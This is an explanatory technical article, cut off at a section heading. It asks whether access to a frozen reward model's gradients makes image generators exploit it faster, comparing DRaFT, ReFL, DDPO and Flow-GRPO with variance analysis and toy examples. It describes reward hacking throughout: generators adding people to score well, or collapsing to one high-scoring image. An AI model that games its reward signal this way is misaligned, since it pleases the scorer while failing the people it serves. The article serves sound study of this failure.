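# Gradient access to a frozen reward model and the speed of its exploitation

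## What does it mean to have gradient access to a frozen reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that scores another system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and image generators because people cannot rate millions of outputs fast enough for a training run. The score is only a prediction of how people would rate an output, and a system trained hard enough to raise it tends to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly and people do not.

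Training can apply that pressure in two ways. It can differentiate the reward model to find which small changes to an output would raise the score, or it can try outputs, score them and make the better-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the first way reaches the bad outputs sooner. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) credits *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) with the hypothesis that it does, because training has direct access to the reward model's derivatives. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls both ways highly prone to the problem and doesn't distinguish between them.

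### The network that gives the score

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the formula's results fit a set of examples, which for a reward model are human ratings or choices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes on pairs of images from more than 100 generators. The network takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, the image's score. It follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first of two images is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the images' scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the vote.

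The running example comes from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, in which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the score of the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10. Stable Diffusion is a public image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), the system being trained is called the policy, and the reward model scores its outputs. Here the policy is the generator. For an image x and prompt c, the score is r(x, c), and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the average of r.

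A frozen reward model's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. Developers freeze it mainly because of the cost of human feedback. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, call collecting that feedback during training impractical, so a model trained once on human annotations replaces the raters. Developers can also replace the reward model from time to time with one trained on fresh judgements, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call preferable for language models. Freezing keeps the training target stable but also preserves the reward model's errors. If the model overrates an image at the first training step, it overrates that image by the same amount at the ten-thousandth, and the policy can keep moving towards it.

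### Two kinds of access

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image, the size Zhang and colleagues used, has 786,432 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The gradient of the score is a second list of the same length. Its i-th entry, ∂r/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score would change if the i-th number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Standard software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

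Gradient access is the ability to compute how small changes to an output would change the reward model's score. It requires the model's parameters and a scoring procedure that is differentiable at every step. Score-only access, also called black-box access, only allows submitting an output and reading its score. Each such evaluation is one reward query. If a picture of a fox scores 6.1, the score alone doesn't show whether the fur or the sky is responsible, but the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect it.

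Each kind of access has its own family of training methods. Reward-gradient methods backpropagate the derivative of the score through the image to the policy's parameters, while policy-gradient methods make sampled images more likely in proportion to their scores. The second name is confusing because policy-gradient methods also compute a gradient, but it is the gradient of the policy's own probabilities, and they use only the score from the reward model.

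A training method can have access to a reward model's gradient without using it. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward, a preference model, and computed its gradient for their comparison runs, but their own method used only the scores. In experiments of this kind, "score-only" describes the algorithm, not whether the reward model is hidden. Clark and colleagues think that ignoring an available gradient wastes information. In other cases there is no gradient to use. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the example of physical simulations that return a result but no derivative. Even then, a developer can train a differentiable network (a surrogate) to predict the scores and follow its gradient, though Uehara and colleagues warn that a good surrogate can be hard to build.

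The same split exists outside training. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two ways to use a reward model with a generator whose parameters are fixed. One generates several images and keeps the highest-scoring one, which requires only scores. The other steers each denoising step along the reward gradient.

### What counts as an exploit

In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, another model of human preference, added a person to the scene, and the score stayed high. Including attractive people had apparently become a way to score well whatever the prompt.

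An exploit is a kind of output that the reward model scores highly and a held-out judge does not. A held-out judge is any measure of quality that training did not use. When a policy finds exploits, most of the literature calls it "reward hacking" or "over-optimization."

Human raters are the best held-out judges, but they are expensive, and many papers use other reward models instead. Kim and Sim did this, and they point out that the substitution is meaningful only if the models have different weaknesses. This is a real concern. Hong and colleagues tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect. HPS, an earlier preference model in the HPSv3 line, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Aesthetic Score did so in 84, which is worse than chance. If a generator learns to draw duplicated limbs, judges like these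 may well miss it.

The onset of exploitation is the point in training after which the score keeps rising while the held-out judge's rating falls. Gao and colleagues made it measurable by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, whose verdicts they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they optimised by drawing n answers and keeping the best-scoring one, the gold score followed

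R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the procedure has moved from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the onset at d = α/2β. Their other method, a form of reinforcement learning, gave a differently shaped curve that also peaked. Both methods work from scores alone, so exploitation does not need gradient access. What is in dispute is whether gradient access hastens it.

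Many runs show no clear peak. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. A plateau like this is weaker evidence of an exploit than a fall in the second model's score, because the policy may have run out of real improvements to make.

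In ordinary improvement, by contrast, the score and the judge's rating rise together. Clark and colleagues saw both phases in one run. The animal pictures got better, and later the generator collapsed to producing nearly the same high-scoring image repeatedly. This collapse fits the definition a little awkwardly, because a judge who rates one picture at a time might be content with every one, and only a judge who looks at the whole batch would object.

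Random error is a separate matter. Suppose that the score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and the result disappoints. Gao and colleagues show that, if both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. With equal variances that is half a point. The gain shrinks but it never turns into a loss, so when quality actually falls, either the noise breaks these assumptions or the reward model is wrong in some systematic way. Gao and colleagues expect that the second is mostly to blame: the policy drifts to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a high score no longer goes with high quality. Nor is this overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model fails on new examples of its task, whereas a policy with an exploit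 can go on scoring well on prompts it has never met.

### Four meanings of "faster"

To say that one method exploits a reward model faster than another can mean any of four things:

1. It needs fewer reward queries.

2. It needs less computation.

3. It needs to move the policy less far from the starting model.

4. It gets a smaller rise in score before the held-out judge's rating turns down.

A method can be faster by one of these measures and slower by another. The most quoted figure in this field, from Clark and colleagues, is based on queries. They report that their method raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method called DDPO, which had reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Counting queries makes sense if each one requires a laboratory test or a payment to a rater. Querying a frozen network on the developer's own machines costs almost nothing,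 so the computer time for the whole run is a more natural measure.

Measuring speed by computation can give a different result. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same generator on the same reward model with two methods, their own score-only method converged in about 1,000 training steps, while DRaFT, the reward-gradient method from Clark and colleagues, took about 4,000. But the score-only method took 12.1 hours and DRaFT took 8.4. (A training step is neither a query nor a fixed amount of work, which is why steps are not on the list.) Memory complicates the comparison further, since Uehara and colleagues rate reward backpropagation as fast but memory-intensive. All these figures measure how soon a method gets high scores, which is only loosely related to how soon it gets undeserved ones.

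Distance from the starting model usually means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)],

where π₀ is the starting model, π the trained policy, and the average runs over outputs x of the trained policy. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and large if the policy now often produces things that the starting model almost never did. Developers care about it because they use it as a leash. Uehara and colleagues write the usual objective as the average reward minus α times this divergence, where α is a strength that the developer chooses. A method that could find exploits close to the starting model would find them well within the leash.

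KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, however, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting its score, and a small, targeted change can affect it a lot. Keeping the best of n samples gives a KL divergence from the original policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for a comparable effect, both while the true reward was rising and after it began to fall, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

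The last measure is the rise in the reward model's score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) uses it for image generators, plotting a held-out judge's rating against the reward model's score instead of time. Gao and colleagues found that their two methods looked much more alike on this kind of plot than when plotted against KL divergence, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. This measure is probably the most informative of the four for the dispute about gradients. If a reward-gradient method only makes the same changes faster, its curve should match the score-only method's curve, and stopping earlier would remove the difference. If its curve turns down at a lower reward-model score, it is finding different errors, or finding the same errors before the real improvements, and stopping earlier would also sacrifice some quality.

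### Brains, and who writes the input

Brains also seem to train a learner with signals from fixed detectors. The genome specifies certain circuits that respond to a cue, such as sweetness on the tongue, and trigger a reward signal or a reflex. Other parts of the brain learn what leads to that signal. The innate detectors correspond to the frozen reward model, and the learning parts to the policy. If the learning parts receive only the strength of the signal, then animals have always had score-only access, and how well their detectors resist exploitation might be some evidence of what withholding gradients can achieve.

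The animal and the image generator also differ in how much control they have over the input, which is easy to confuse with gradient access. The generator sets every pixel that its reward model receives, whereas an animal affects the light on its retina only indirectly, through how its body and the world respond when it moves its muscles. Gradient access lets a learner work out which change to the input would raise the score, but the learner also needs control of the input to make that change.

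Gradient access and control over the input can exist separately. If an animal's brain could compute the gradient of a visual detector with respect to every receptor in the eye, it would know exactly which speckle of light excites the detector most, but it would have no way to produce that speckle. A generator trained by DDPO, by contrast, controls the whole picture but has only scores to learn from.

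The distinction between using gradients and controlling the input matters most for exploits made of fine detail. Kim and Sim liken reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image alter a classifier's answer while the visible content stays the same. Such an exploit requires coordinated changes to many pixels. A gradient makes these changes easy to find, but a learner can make them only if it directly controls the input being judged. When researchers train the same generator against the same reward model with and without gradients, they vary the use of gradients while keeping control of the input constant. Comparing a generator with an animal varies both, so if the animal's detectors turn out to be harder to exploit, the missing gradient is only one possible explanation.

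## How does each method turn a reward model into a training update?

Training the same generator with and without the reward model's gradient isolates the effect of gradient access only if the two runs are otherwise identical. They usually differ in several other ways, which we can see by following one training update of each method from start to finish.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

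A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion removes noise in a fixed number of steps, 50 in the experiments with animal prompts. At each step the network takes the current noisy array xₜ, the prompt c and the step number t, and predicts how much of the array is noise. Removing all the predicted noise at once would give a rough guess at the finished picture. The sampler, which is the procedure that runs the steps, moves only part of the way towards that guess, and many samplers then add a little fresh noise:

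xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, c, t; θ) + σₜεₜ

Here θ are the network's parameters, μ is the point computed from its prediction, εₜ is fresh normally distributed noise and σₜ sets the size of that noise. The steps count down, so x₀ is the finished picture. Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, describe a setting that scales σₜ. Its range runs from a fully random sampler called DDPM to a deterministic one called DDIM, where σₜ is zero and the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

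Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, the decoder, expands the final latent into pixels.

### Backpropagating the score

In a 2020 forum exchange about OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued for replacing reinforcement learning, which he had tried and found unstable, with gradient ascent directly on the differentiable reward model. Another participant asked whether anyone had done this with human feedback, and Gwern knew of no examples. Image researchers took up the idea in 2023.

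The plainest version is DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), from Clark and colleagues. Suppose that the prompt is "fox". DRaFT draws some starting noise, runs all 50 steps, decodes the latent and gets a score from the aesthetic predictor. Then it works backwards:

1. Backpropagation through the reward model gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value.

2. Backpropagation through the decoder converts this into a derivative with respect to the final latent.

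3. The final latent depends on θ through the last sampling step, and also through the step before it, and so on back to the starting noise. The chain rule adds up these 50 contributions.

4. The optimiser moves θ a little in the direction that raises the score.

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, and this chain runs a large network 50 times. To save memory, Clark and colleagues freeze the generator's original weights and train only small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. They also store only the latent at the start of each step and recompute the other intermediate results during the backward pass, which takes extra time.

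The long chain also makes the gradient explode, or grow rapidly with the number of steps it passes through. DRaFT-K avoids this by differentiating through only the last K steps and treating everything before them as a constant. K = 1 used computation most efficiently. Training on one step out of 50 works because the same parameters are used at every step, so a change learned at the end affects the whole process. When Clark and colleagues switched the trained matrices on for just the last few steps, the pictures barely changed. A substantial difference required at least 10 to 20 steps.

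When K = 1, DRaFT-LV computes several reward gradients from each generated image. It makes several copies of the finished latent, adds a small amount of noise to each, removes the noise in one step and sums the gradients. Using two copies adds about 10% to the computation and makes training roughly twice as efficient, because the gradient estimate is less noisy.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related method, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), a few months before DRaFT. ReFL runs a 40-step process up to a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th, jumps straight to the predicted clean picture, scores it and backpropagates through the jump. Xu and colleagues chose this window by scoring the predicted picture at every stage. All the scores were low up to step 15, and the reward model could generally tell good pictures from bad ones only after step 30.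 ReFL also keeps training on ordinary captioned images to slow overfitting to the reward model.

Xu and colleagues report that using only the last step's gradient made training very unstable and gave bad results, so they pick the step at random. Clark and colleagues, however, found that using only that gradient was the most efficient option. Limits on gradient size don't seem to explain the difference, since DRaFT-1 trained about equally well at every limit Clark's group tried. LoRA might explain it, because it restricts how far the generator can move, but nobody seems to have checked.

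### Reinforcing the noise that worked

Xu and colleagues used the reward model's gradient partly because they thought they couldn't use reinforcement learning on a diffusion model. Reinforcement learning, as developers apply it to language models, needs the probability of a whole output, which a diffusion model can't provide. A month later, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by using the probability of each denoising step instead.

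Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), treats the making of a picture as a chain of 50 random decisions. At each one the policy sees the prompt, the step number and the current latent, and its action is the next latent. The reward arrives only at the end. Because the noise in each step is normally distributed, the probability of each decision has a simple formula:

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c; θ) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t; θ)‖² / 2σₜ² + constant

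Training makes a decision more likely by moving μ towards the xₜ₋₁ that the sampler produced. The two differ only by the random noise the sampler added. So DDPO shifts the generator towards the effects of that noise if the fox picture scores well, and away from them if it scores badly.

A full DDPO update starts with 256 pictures and all their intermediate latents. The reward model contributes only a single score for each finished picture. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. It subtracts the mean from each new score and divides by the standard deviation, so the normalised score is positive only if the picture scored above the average for its prompt. It then multiplies the gradient of each denoising step's log-probability by this normalised score and sums the results over all 50 steps.

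In the basic version, every update requires fresh pictures. A second version makes four updates from each batch of 256 pictures. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the pictures, so DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the decision's new probability to its old one. This correction becomes unreliable when the two policies differ too much. DDPO therefore clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move a decision's probability more than 0.01% from its old value within a round. Black and colleagues note that this range is very small for reinforcement learning.

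### Flow-GRPO and its successors

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity v and the picture follows it from noise (t = 1) to image (t = 0). Nothing in this process is random after the starting noise, so the decisions have no usable probabilities and the policy has little variety to learn from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by replacing the deterministic equation dx = v dt with a random one:

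dx = [v + (σ²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ dw

The last term adds noise, and the extra term in the brackets compensates for it, so that at every moment the distribution of partly finished pictures is the same as it would be without the noise. Too little noise slows the policy's exploration, while too much ruins the pictures, so they receive no reward.

The rest comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method for training language models. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and each picture's weight is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues clip the probability ratios, as DDPO does, and add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also generate the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, because rough pictures proved informative enough.

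Later score-only methods mostly adjust one part of this recipe. Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating a picture the same credit for the final score. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) both try to improve on this. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses pictures from earlier versions of the policy and corrects for the mismatch with probability ratios. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to cleaning up recorded speech, adds noise only in a window of early steps and trains only on those. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) does not use the random equation. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still states the basic objective with the clipped ratio and the KL penalty.

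### Two formulas for one gradient

Both families try to raise the same quantity, the average score J(θ) = E[r(x)]. Leaving the prompt aside, and writing p(x; θ) for the probability density of the policy's outputs, this is

J(θ) = ∫ r(x) p(x; θ) dx.

There are two ways to differentiate it. One is to differentiate the density. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, this gives the score-function form:

∇J = E[r(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]

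(The "score" in this name is a statistician's term for ∇log p and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.) The other way is to write the output as x = g(θ, ε), where ε is all the random noise that went into it. The distribution of ε doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative can go inside the average. This gives the pathwise form:

∇J = E[(∂r/∂x)(∂x/∂θ)]

DDPO estimates the first expression from samples, and DRaFT estimates the second. The two expressions are equal because both are the derivative of the same function.

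A small example makes this less abstract. Let the output be a single number x = θ + σε, let the reward be r(x) = x², and set θ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The average reward is θ² + σ², so the true gradient is 2θ = 2. For normal noise, ∇log p = (x − θ)/σ². Now take two equally likely draws, ε = 1 and ε = −1:

| Noise | Output x | Pathwise estimate, 2x | Score-function estimate, x²(x − θ)/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
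| +1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −8.1 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The averages agree exactly, but the individual estimates differ widely, and one of the score-function estimates has the wrong sign. This scatter is the estimator's variance, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect gradients to be faster.

The same argument applies to a chain of sampling steps. The log-probability of the chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that doesn't involve θ. Differentiating this sum gives DDPO's formula. For the pathwise gradient, ε now includes both the starting noise and the fresh noise from every step.

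The equality requires both methods to use the same random sampler and to differentiate through all of it. It also requires a continuous reward. Suppose the reward is one if a detector counts exactly four giraffes in a picture and zero otherwise. A tiny change to the pixels almost never alters the count, so the pathwise gradient is zero nearly everywhere and training stalls. The score-function form still works because it only needs some pictures to score higher than others. Ordinary neural reward models are continuous, so this requirement is not much of a restriction for them.

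Gradient access alone therefore doesn't change the training objective. If an exploit raises the average score, both formulas push the model towards it equally hard on average. The two runs could still end up with different models, partly because noise sends them along different paths. Both Clark and colleagues and Black and colleagues also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A noisier gradient then produces smaller steps in a consistent direction, even when its average is the same.

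### What makes them differ in practice

None of the published methods computes the plain gradient of J.

| Method | Steps that the update covers | Other departures from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | Limit on gradient size |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Limit on gradient size |
| DRaFT-LV | Last one, on several re-noised copies | Limit on gradient size |
| ReFL | One random late step | Scores a predicted picture; extra training on captioned images |
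| DDPO | All 50 | Limit on gradient size; normalised scores; clipped ratios in the multi-update version |
| Flow-GRPO | All 10 training steps | Normalised scores; clipped ratios; KL penalty |

Truncation is probably the most important difference for the dispute about exploits. The full gradient is a sum of contributions, one for each step at which the parameters act, and DRaFT-K keeps only the last K. The score-function form sums over the same steps, and with a random sampler, each of its terms has the same expected value as the matching pathwise term. The two methods would therefore still agree on average if researchers truncated both at the same point, but researchers usually don't. DRaFT-1 and DDPO, for example, differ in the number of steps they use (one versus 50) as well as in whether they use the reward model's gradients or only its scores.

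Truncation greatly changes the direction of the update. Clark and colleagues found that the one-step gradient is nearly perpendicular to gradients taken through more than 30 steps, so DRaFT-1 updates the parameters in a direction almost unrelated to the full gradient. Late sampling steps tend to settle fine detail, so truncation alone might bias training towards exploits made of fine detail. An observer could easily blame gradient access for this bias. Score-only methods can have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a DDPO implementation that covers only two steps because more would not fit in memory.

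The samplers usually differ too. DRaFT's main experiments used DDIM, which adds no noise after the start. The score-function formula divides by σₜ², so it is undefined when σₜ is zero. This difference probably matters less, because Clark and colleagues got similar results with a random sampler. For flow models, the random equation is guaranteed to match the deterministic one only for the original generator. After reinforcement learning, the two could stop matching. If they did, a developer who trained with one and generated pictures with the other would not be optimising exactly what users see.

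Normalising the scores subtracts a constant and divides by the standard deviation, and only the division changes the objective. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero, and can greatly reduce the scatter of the estimates. In the example above, subtracting 1 from the reward turns the estimates of 12.1 and −8.1 into 2.1 and 1.9. If fox scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and whale scores have one of 1 point, the division makes a difference of 0.1 points between foxes count as much as a full point between whales. When all the pictures for a prompt are about equally good, this amplifies small differences in score, which may be mostly the reward model's errors.

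Ratio clipping limits how fast the policy changes, so part of any speed advantage for DRaFT over DDPO comes from a safety limit that DDPO's designers chose. KL penalties change the training objective. Flow-GRPO, unlike DDPO, uses one, and Liu and colleagues report that it prevented most exploitation but made training longer. Reward-gradient methods can also use a KL penalty. Clark and colleagues tried one based on the squared difference between the old and new noise predictions at the last step, though they preferred to scale down the LoRA matrices after training. If a score-only run with a penalty resists exploitation better than a reward-gradient run without one, the penalty is a more likely cause than the lack of gradient access.

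### What each method costs

Reward-gradient methods need a lot of memory. DRaFT needs LoRA and recomputation to fit the full chain on the hardware, although memory is mostly not a problem when K = 1. Policy-gradient methods can avoid this problem in principle, because they treat the stored latents as fixed data and can differentiate one step at a time. An implementation that sums the log-probabilities before differentiating loses this advantage.

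A differentiable substitute for a reward that has no derivative may measure something else. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures that compress well, using the size of the JPEG file as the reward. Standard JPEG software has no derivative, so Clark and colleagues rewrote the algorithm in differentiable form for a similar experiment. However, they rewarded a small difference between the picture and its decompressed copy, which is related to file size but not the same. Another of Black and colleagues' rewards is even harder to convert. A vision-language model describes the picture in words, and a second model compares the description with the prompt, but the step of choosing words has no derivative.

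A method that uses only scores has to average over many pictures to separate useful changes from sampling noise. DDPO used 256 pictures per round in the animal experiments, while DRaFT made each update from four.

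## How much faster should gradients find an exploit, in theory?

That averaging takes more work as outputs get larger, and images are large outputs. We can see how the work grows by first considering a reward model with no errors, so that the two families of methods can differ only in speed.

### A straight slope in 16,384 dimensions

Let the output be a list of d numbers,

x = m + s·e,

where m is the list that training adjusts, e is a list of independent standard normal draws and s sets the size of the noise. The reward rises in a straight line along one direction and doesn't change along the others. Choose the axes so that this direction is the first coordinate, with a slope of 1. Then r(x) = x₁, and the true gradient with respect to m is (1, 0, 0, …, 0).

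The pathwise estimate, which reward-gradient methods use, equals this gradient for every sample. It has no variance, so one sample is enough.

The score-function estimate, which policy-gradient methods use, multiplies the reward by e/s. If we subtract the mean reward first, s cancels out and the estimate is e₁·e. Its first coordinate, e₁², has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Each of the other d − 1 coordinates, e₁eᵢ, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is therefore d + 1 and the squared signal is 1, a ratio of d + 1. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas et al., 2026) derives the same ratio for a reward that adds up all the coordinates, and its simulations in up to 128 dimensions agree.

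Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 image has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Averaging N samples divides the variance by N, so it takes about 16,400 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Even then, the estimate typically points about 45 degrees away from the true direction. With 256 samples, DDPO's batch size, the noise would be eight times as large as the signal and the angle would be about 83 degrees.

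A learner can take many small steps along poor gradient estimates and let the errors cancel, instead of waiting for a good one. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) analyses a method that picks a random direction, measures the slope along it and moves downhill in proportion to that slope. The squared length of the resulting gradient estimate averages at most n + 4 times that of the true gradient, where n is the number of dimensions. The steps therefore have to be about n times shorter, and the search usually needs at most n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent.

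No method that uses only scores can avoid this slowdown in general. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) compared how many steps a learner needs to get within ε of the best value. With gradients, it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. If it can instead score two candidates under the same random conditions at each step, it needs on the order of d/ε², and they proved that no algorithm with this information can do better. With only one noisy score per step, the worst case rises to d²/ε².

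A frozen reward model is closer to the d/ε² case, because it always gives the same picture the same score, so a learner can compare two nearby pictures without noise. The factor of d arises because a gradient consists of d numbers and each reward query returns only one. Backpropagation computes all d at once, and according to Nesterov this takes at most four times as much computation as the score, provided there is enough memory for the intermediate results.

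These guarantees are for convex problems, which have no false optimum to get stuck in, and neural reward models aren't convex. Nesterov also gives bounds for non-convex functions, but they guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the slope is close to zero, which could just as well be an exploit as a good picture.

### Why the real factor is smaller

Clark and colleagues reported a 200-fold advantage, far below 16,000. One likely reason is that training adjusts the generator's parameters rather than the latent itself, and changing one parameter changes many numbers in the latent together. If the policy can effectively move its output in only k independent directions, noise in the other directions has no effect on the update. If the reward's slope also lies entirely within those k directions, the variance is k + 1 instead of d + 1, so about 200 samples would be enough when k =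 200.

But the slope may lie partly outside them. The score then also varies with features of the picture that the policy can't control, and this variation acts as extra noise. If a fraction ρ of the squared slope lies within the policy's reach, the ratio of variance to squared signal is

k/ρ + 1.

With k = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the learner needs about 2,000 samples. If the slope has no special relation to the policy's directions, ρ is about k/d and the ratio is back to d + 1. So having few directions helps only if they are the ones that affect the score. This is plausible for a large, visible change such as a brighter background, but less so for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, so the speed advantage of gradients may well be greater for exploits made of fine detail.

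*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) covers an even more extreme case, training a language model without any backward pass. This would be infeasible if the slowdown were always as large as the number of parameters.

Another reason is that the pathwise estimate is noiseless only in the toy example. In a real run, prompts and starting noise vary, and a change that improves a fox may not improve a whale, so reward-gradient methods also have to average over this variation. Once an estimate is fairly accurate, making it more accurate hardly speeds up training, because the reward's curvature limits how large each step can safely be.

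### Adding a ripple

Now suppose that the reward model has a fine-grained error. Each coordinate of the output earns

x + 0.05·sin(100x)

points, and only the x is real quality. The sine is a small ripple that repeats every 0.063 units.

A learner that starts at x = 0 follows the noiseless gradient, 1 + 5cos(100x), which is 6 at the start. It climbs until the gradient reaches zero, at x ≈ 0.018, and stops there. By then it has gained about 0.067 points per coordinate, of which 0.018 are real and 0.049 come from the ripple. Over 16,384 coordinates, the gain is about 1,090 points, of which about 800 are false.

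Stopping this run earlier wouldn't help, because five-sixths of every point gained at the start is false, a larger share than at the end. The example is fairly mild, since the true quality never falls. If the pattern that earns the false points also spoiled the picture, a held-out judge's rating could fall from the first step.

Now give the policy noise of size s = 0.05. Training then raises the average score of the noisy outputs. The noise carries x back and forth over several ripples, so the peaks and troughs cancel. In general, averaging over the noise multiplies the height of the ripple by

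exp(−(100s)²/2),

which is about four in a million for s = 0.05. What remains is practically a straight slope of 1. The learner no longer gets stuck at 0.018, and nearly every point it gains is real.

This calculation is the same however the learner estimates the gradient, because the ripple has disappeared from the objective and both estimates are unbiased for that objective. If s is only 0.001, however, the ripple keeps 99.5% of its height, and score-only training moves toward the same false peak as gradient training.

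Noise can hide an exploit only if the exploit is narrow compared with the noise. For this ripple, the false peak disappears once s exceeds about 0.018. If the ripple were ten times wider and ten times higher, 0.5·sin(10x), its slopes would be just as steep, but noise of 0.05 would leave it with 88% of its height. Both methods would then stop at about x = 0.18, with about 70% of the gain false. Adding a little noise to the latent is therefore unlikely to stop a generator from exploiting a model that overrates attractive people.

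The choice of estimate still affects how many samples are needed. In one dimension with s = 0.05, the pathwise estimate is noisier than the score-function estimate. The slope at a random point on the ripple ranges from −4 to 6, with a variance of 12.5. The score-function estimate uses the ripple's height rather than its slope. With the mean reward subtracted, it equals e² + e·sin(100m + 5e) and has a variance of 2.5.

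In many dimensions this reverses. The pathwise estimate for each coordinate depends on that coordinate alone, so its variance stays at 12.5. The score-function estimate multiplies one coordinate's noise by the total reward, which contains the random ups and downs of all the others. Each extra dimension adds 1.5, so the variance per coordinate is

2.5 + 1.5(d − 1),

or about 24,600 for d = 16,384. The pathwise estimate is already better from eight dimensions upwards, and for a full latent it needs about 2,000 times fewer samples.

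| Noise s | Method | Where training leads | Samples needed at x = 0 for noise to equal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Reward-gradient | False peak near 0.018 | 1 |
| 0.001 | Policy-gradient | False peak near 0.018 | About 16,400 |
| 0.05 | Reward-gradient | Up the real slope | About 13 |
| 0.05 | Policy-gradient | Up the real slope | About 24,600 |

In this example, the noise determines which errors the learner finds, and the method determines how many samples it needs. On a plot of true quality against the reward model's score, two runs with the same noise would follow the same curve, and a run with less noise would fall below it.

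A typical experiment compares the first row of the table with the last. Policy-gradient methods need noise because they have nothing to learn from without it. Reward-gradient methods work without noise, and developers often leave it out. If the noisy run then has fewer fine-grained exploits, the noise can explain the difference, even if the missing gradient has no effect. A developer could add the same noise to the reward-gradient method and get the same protection with much less compute.

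It is less clear how well this carries over to diffusion models. The example adds noise directly to the output that the reward model scores. In a diffusion model, most of the noise enters at intermediate steps, and later steps remove noise, so a policy could remove the early noise and still produce a precise pattern at the end. Only noise that remains in the finished picture can hide a narrow exploit, and the decoder spreads noise in the latent over many pixels in complicated ways. Clark and colleagues got similar results with and without noise in the sampler, which might mean that sampler noise doesn't hide much in practice.

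### Steps, cliffs and long chains

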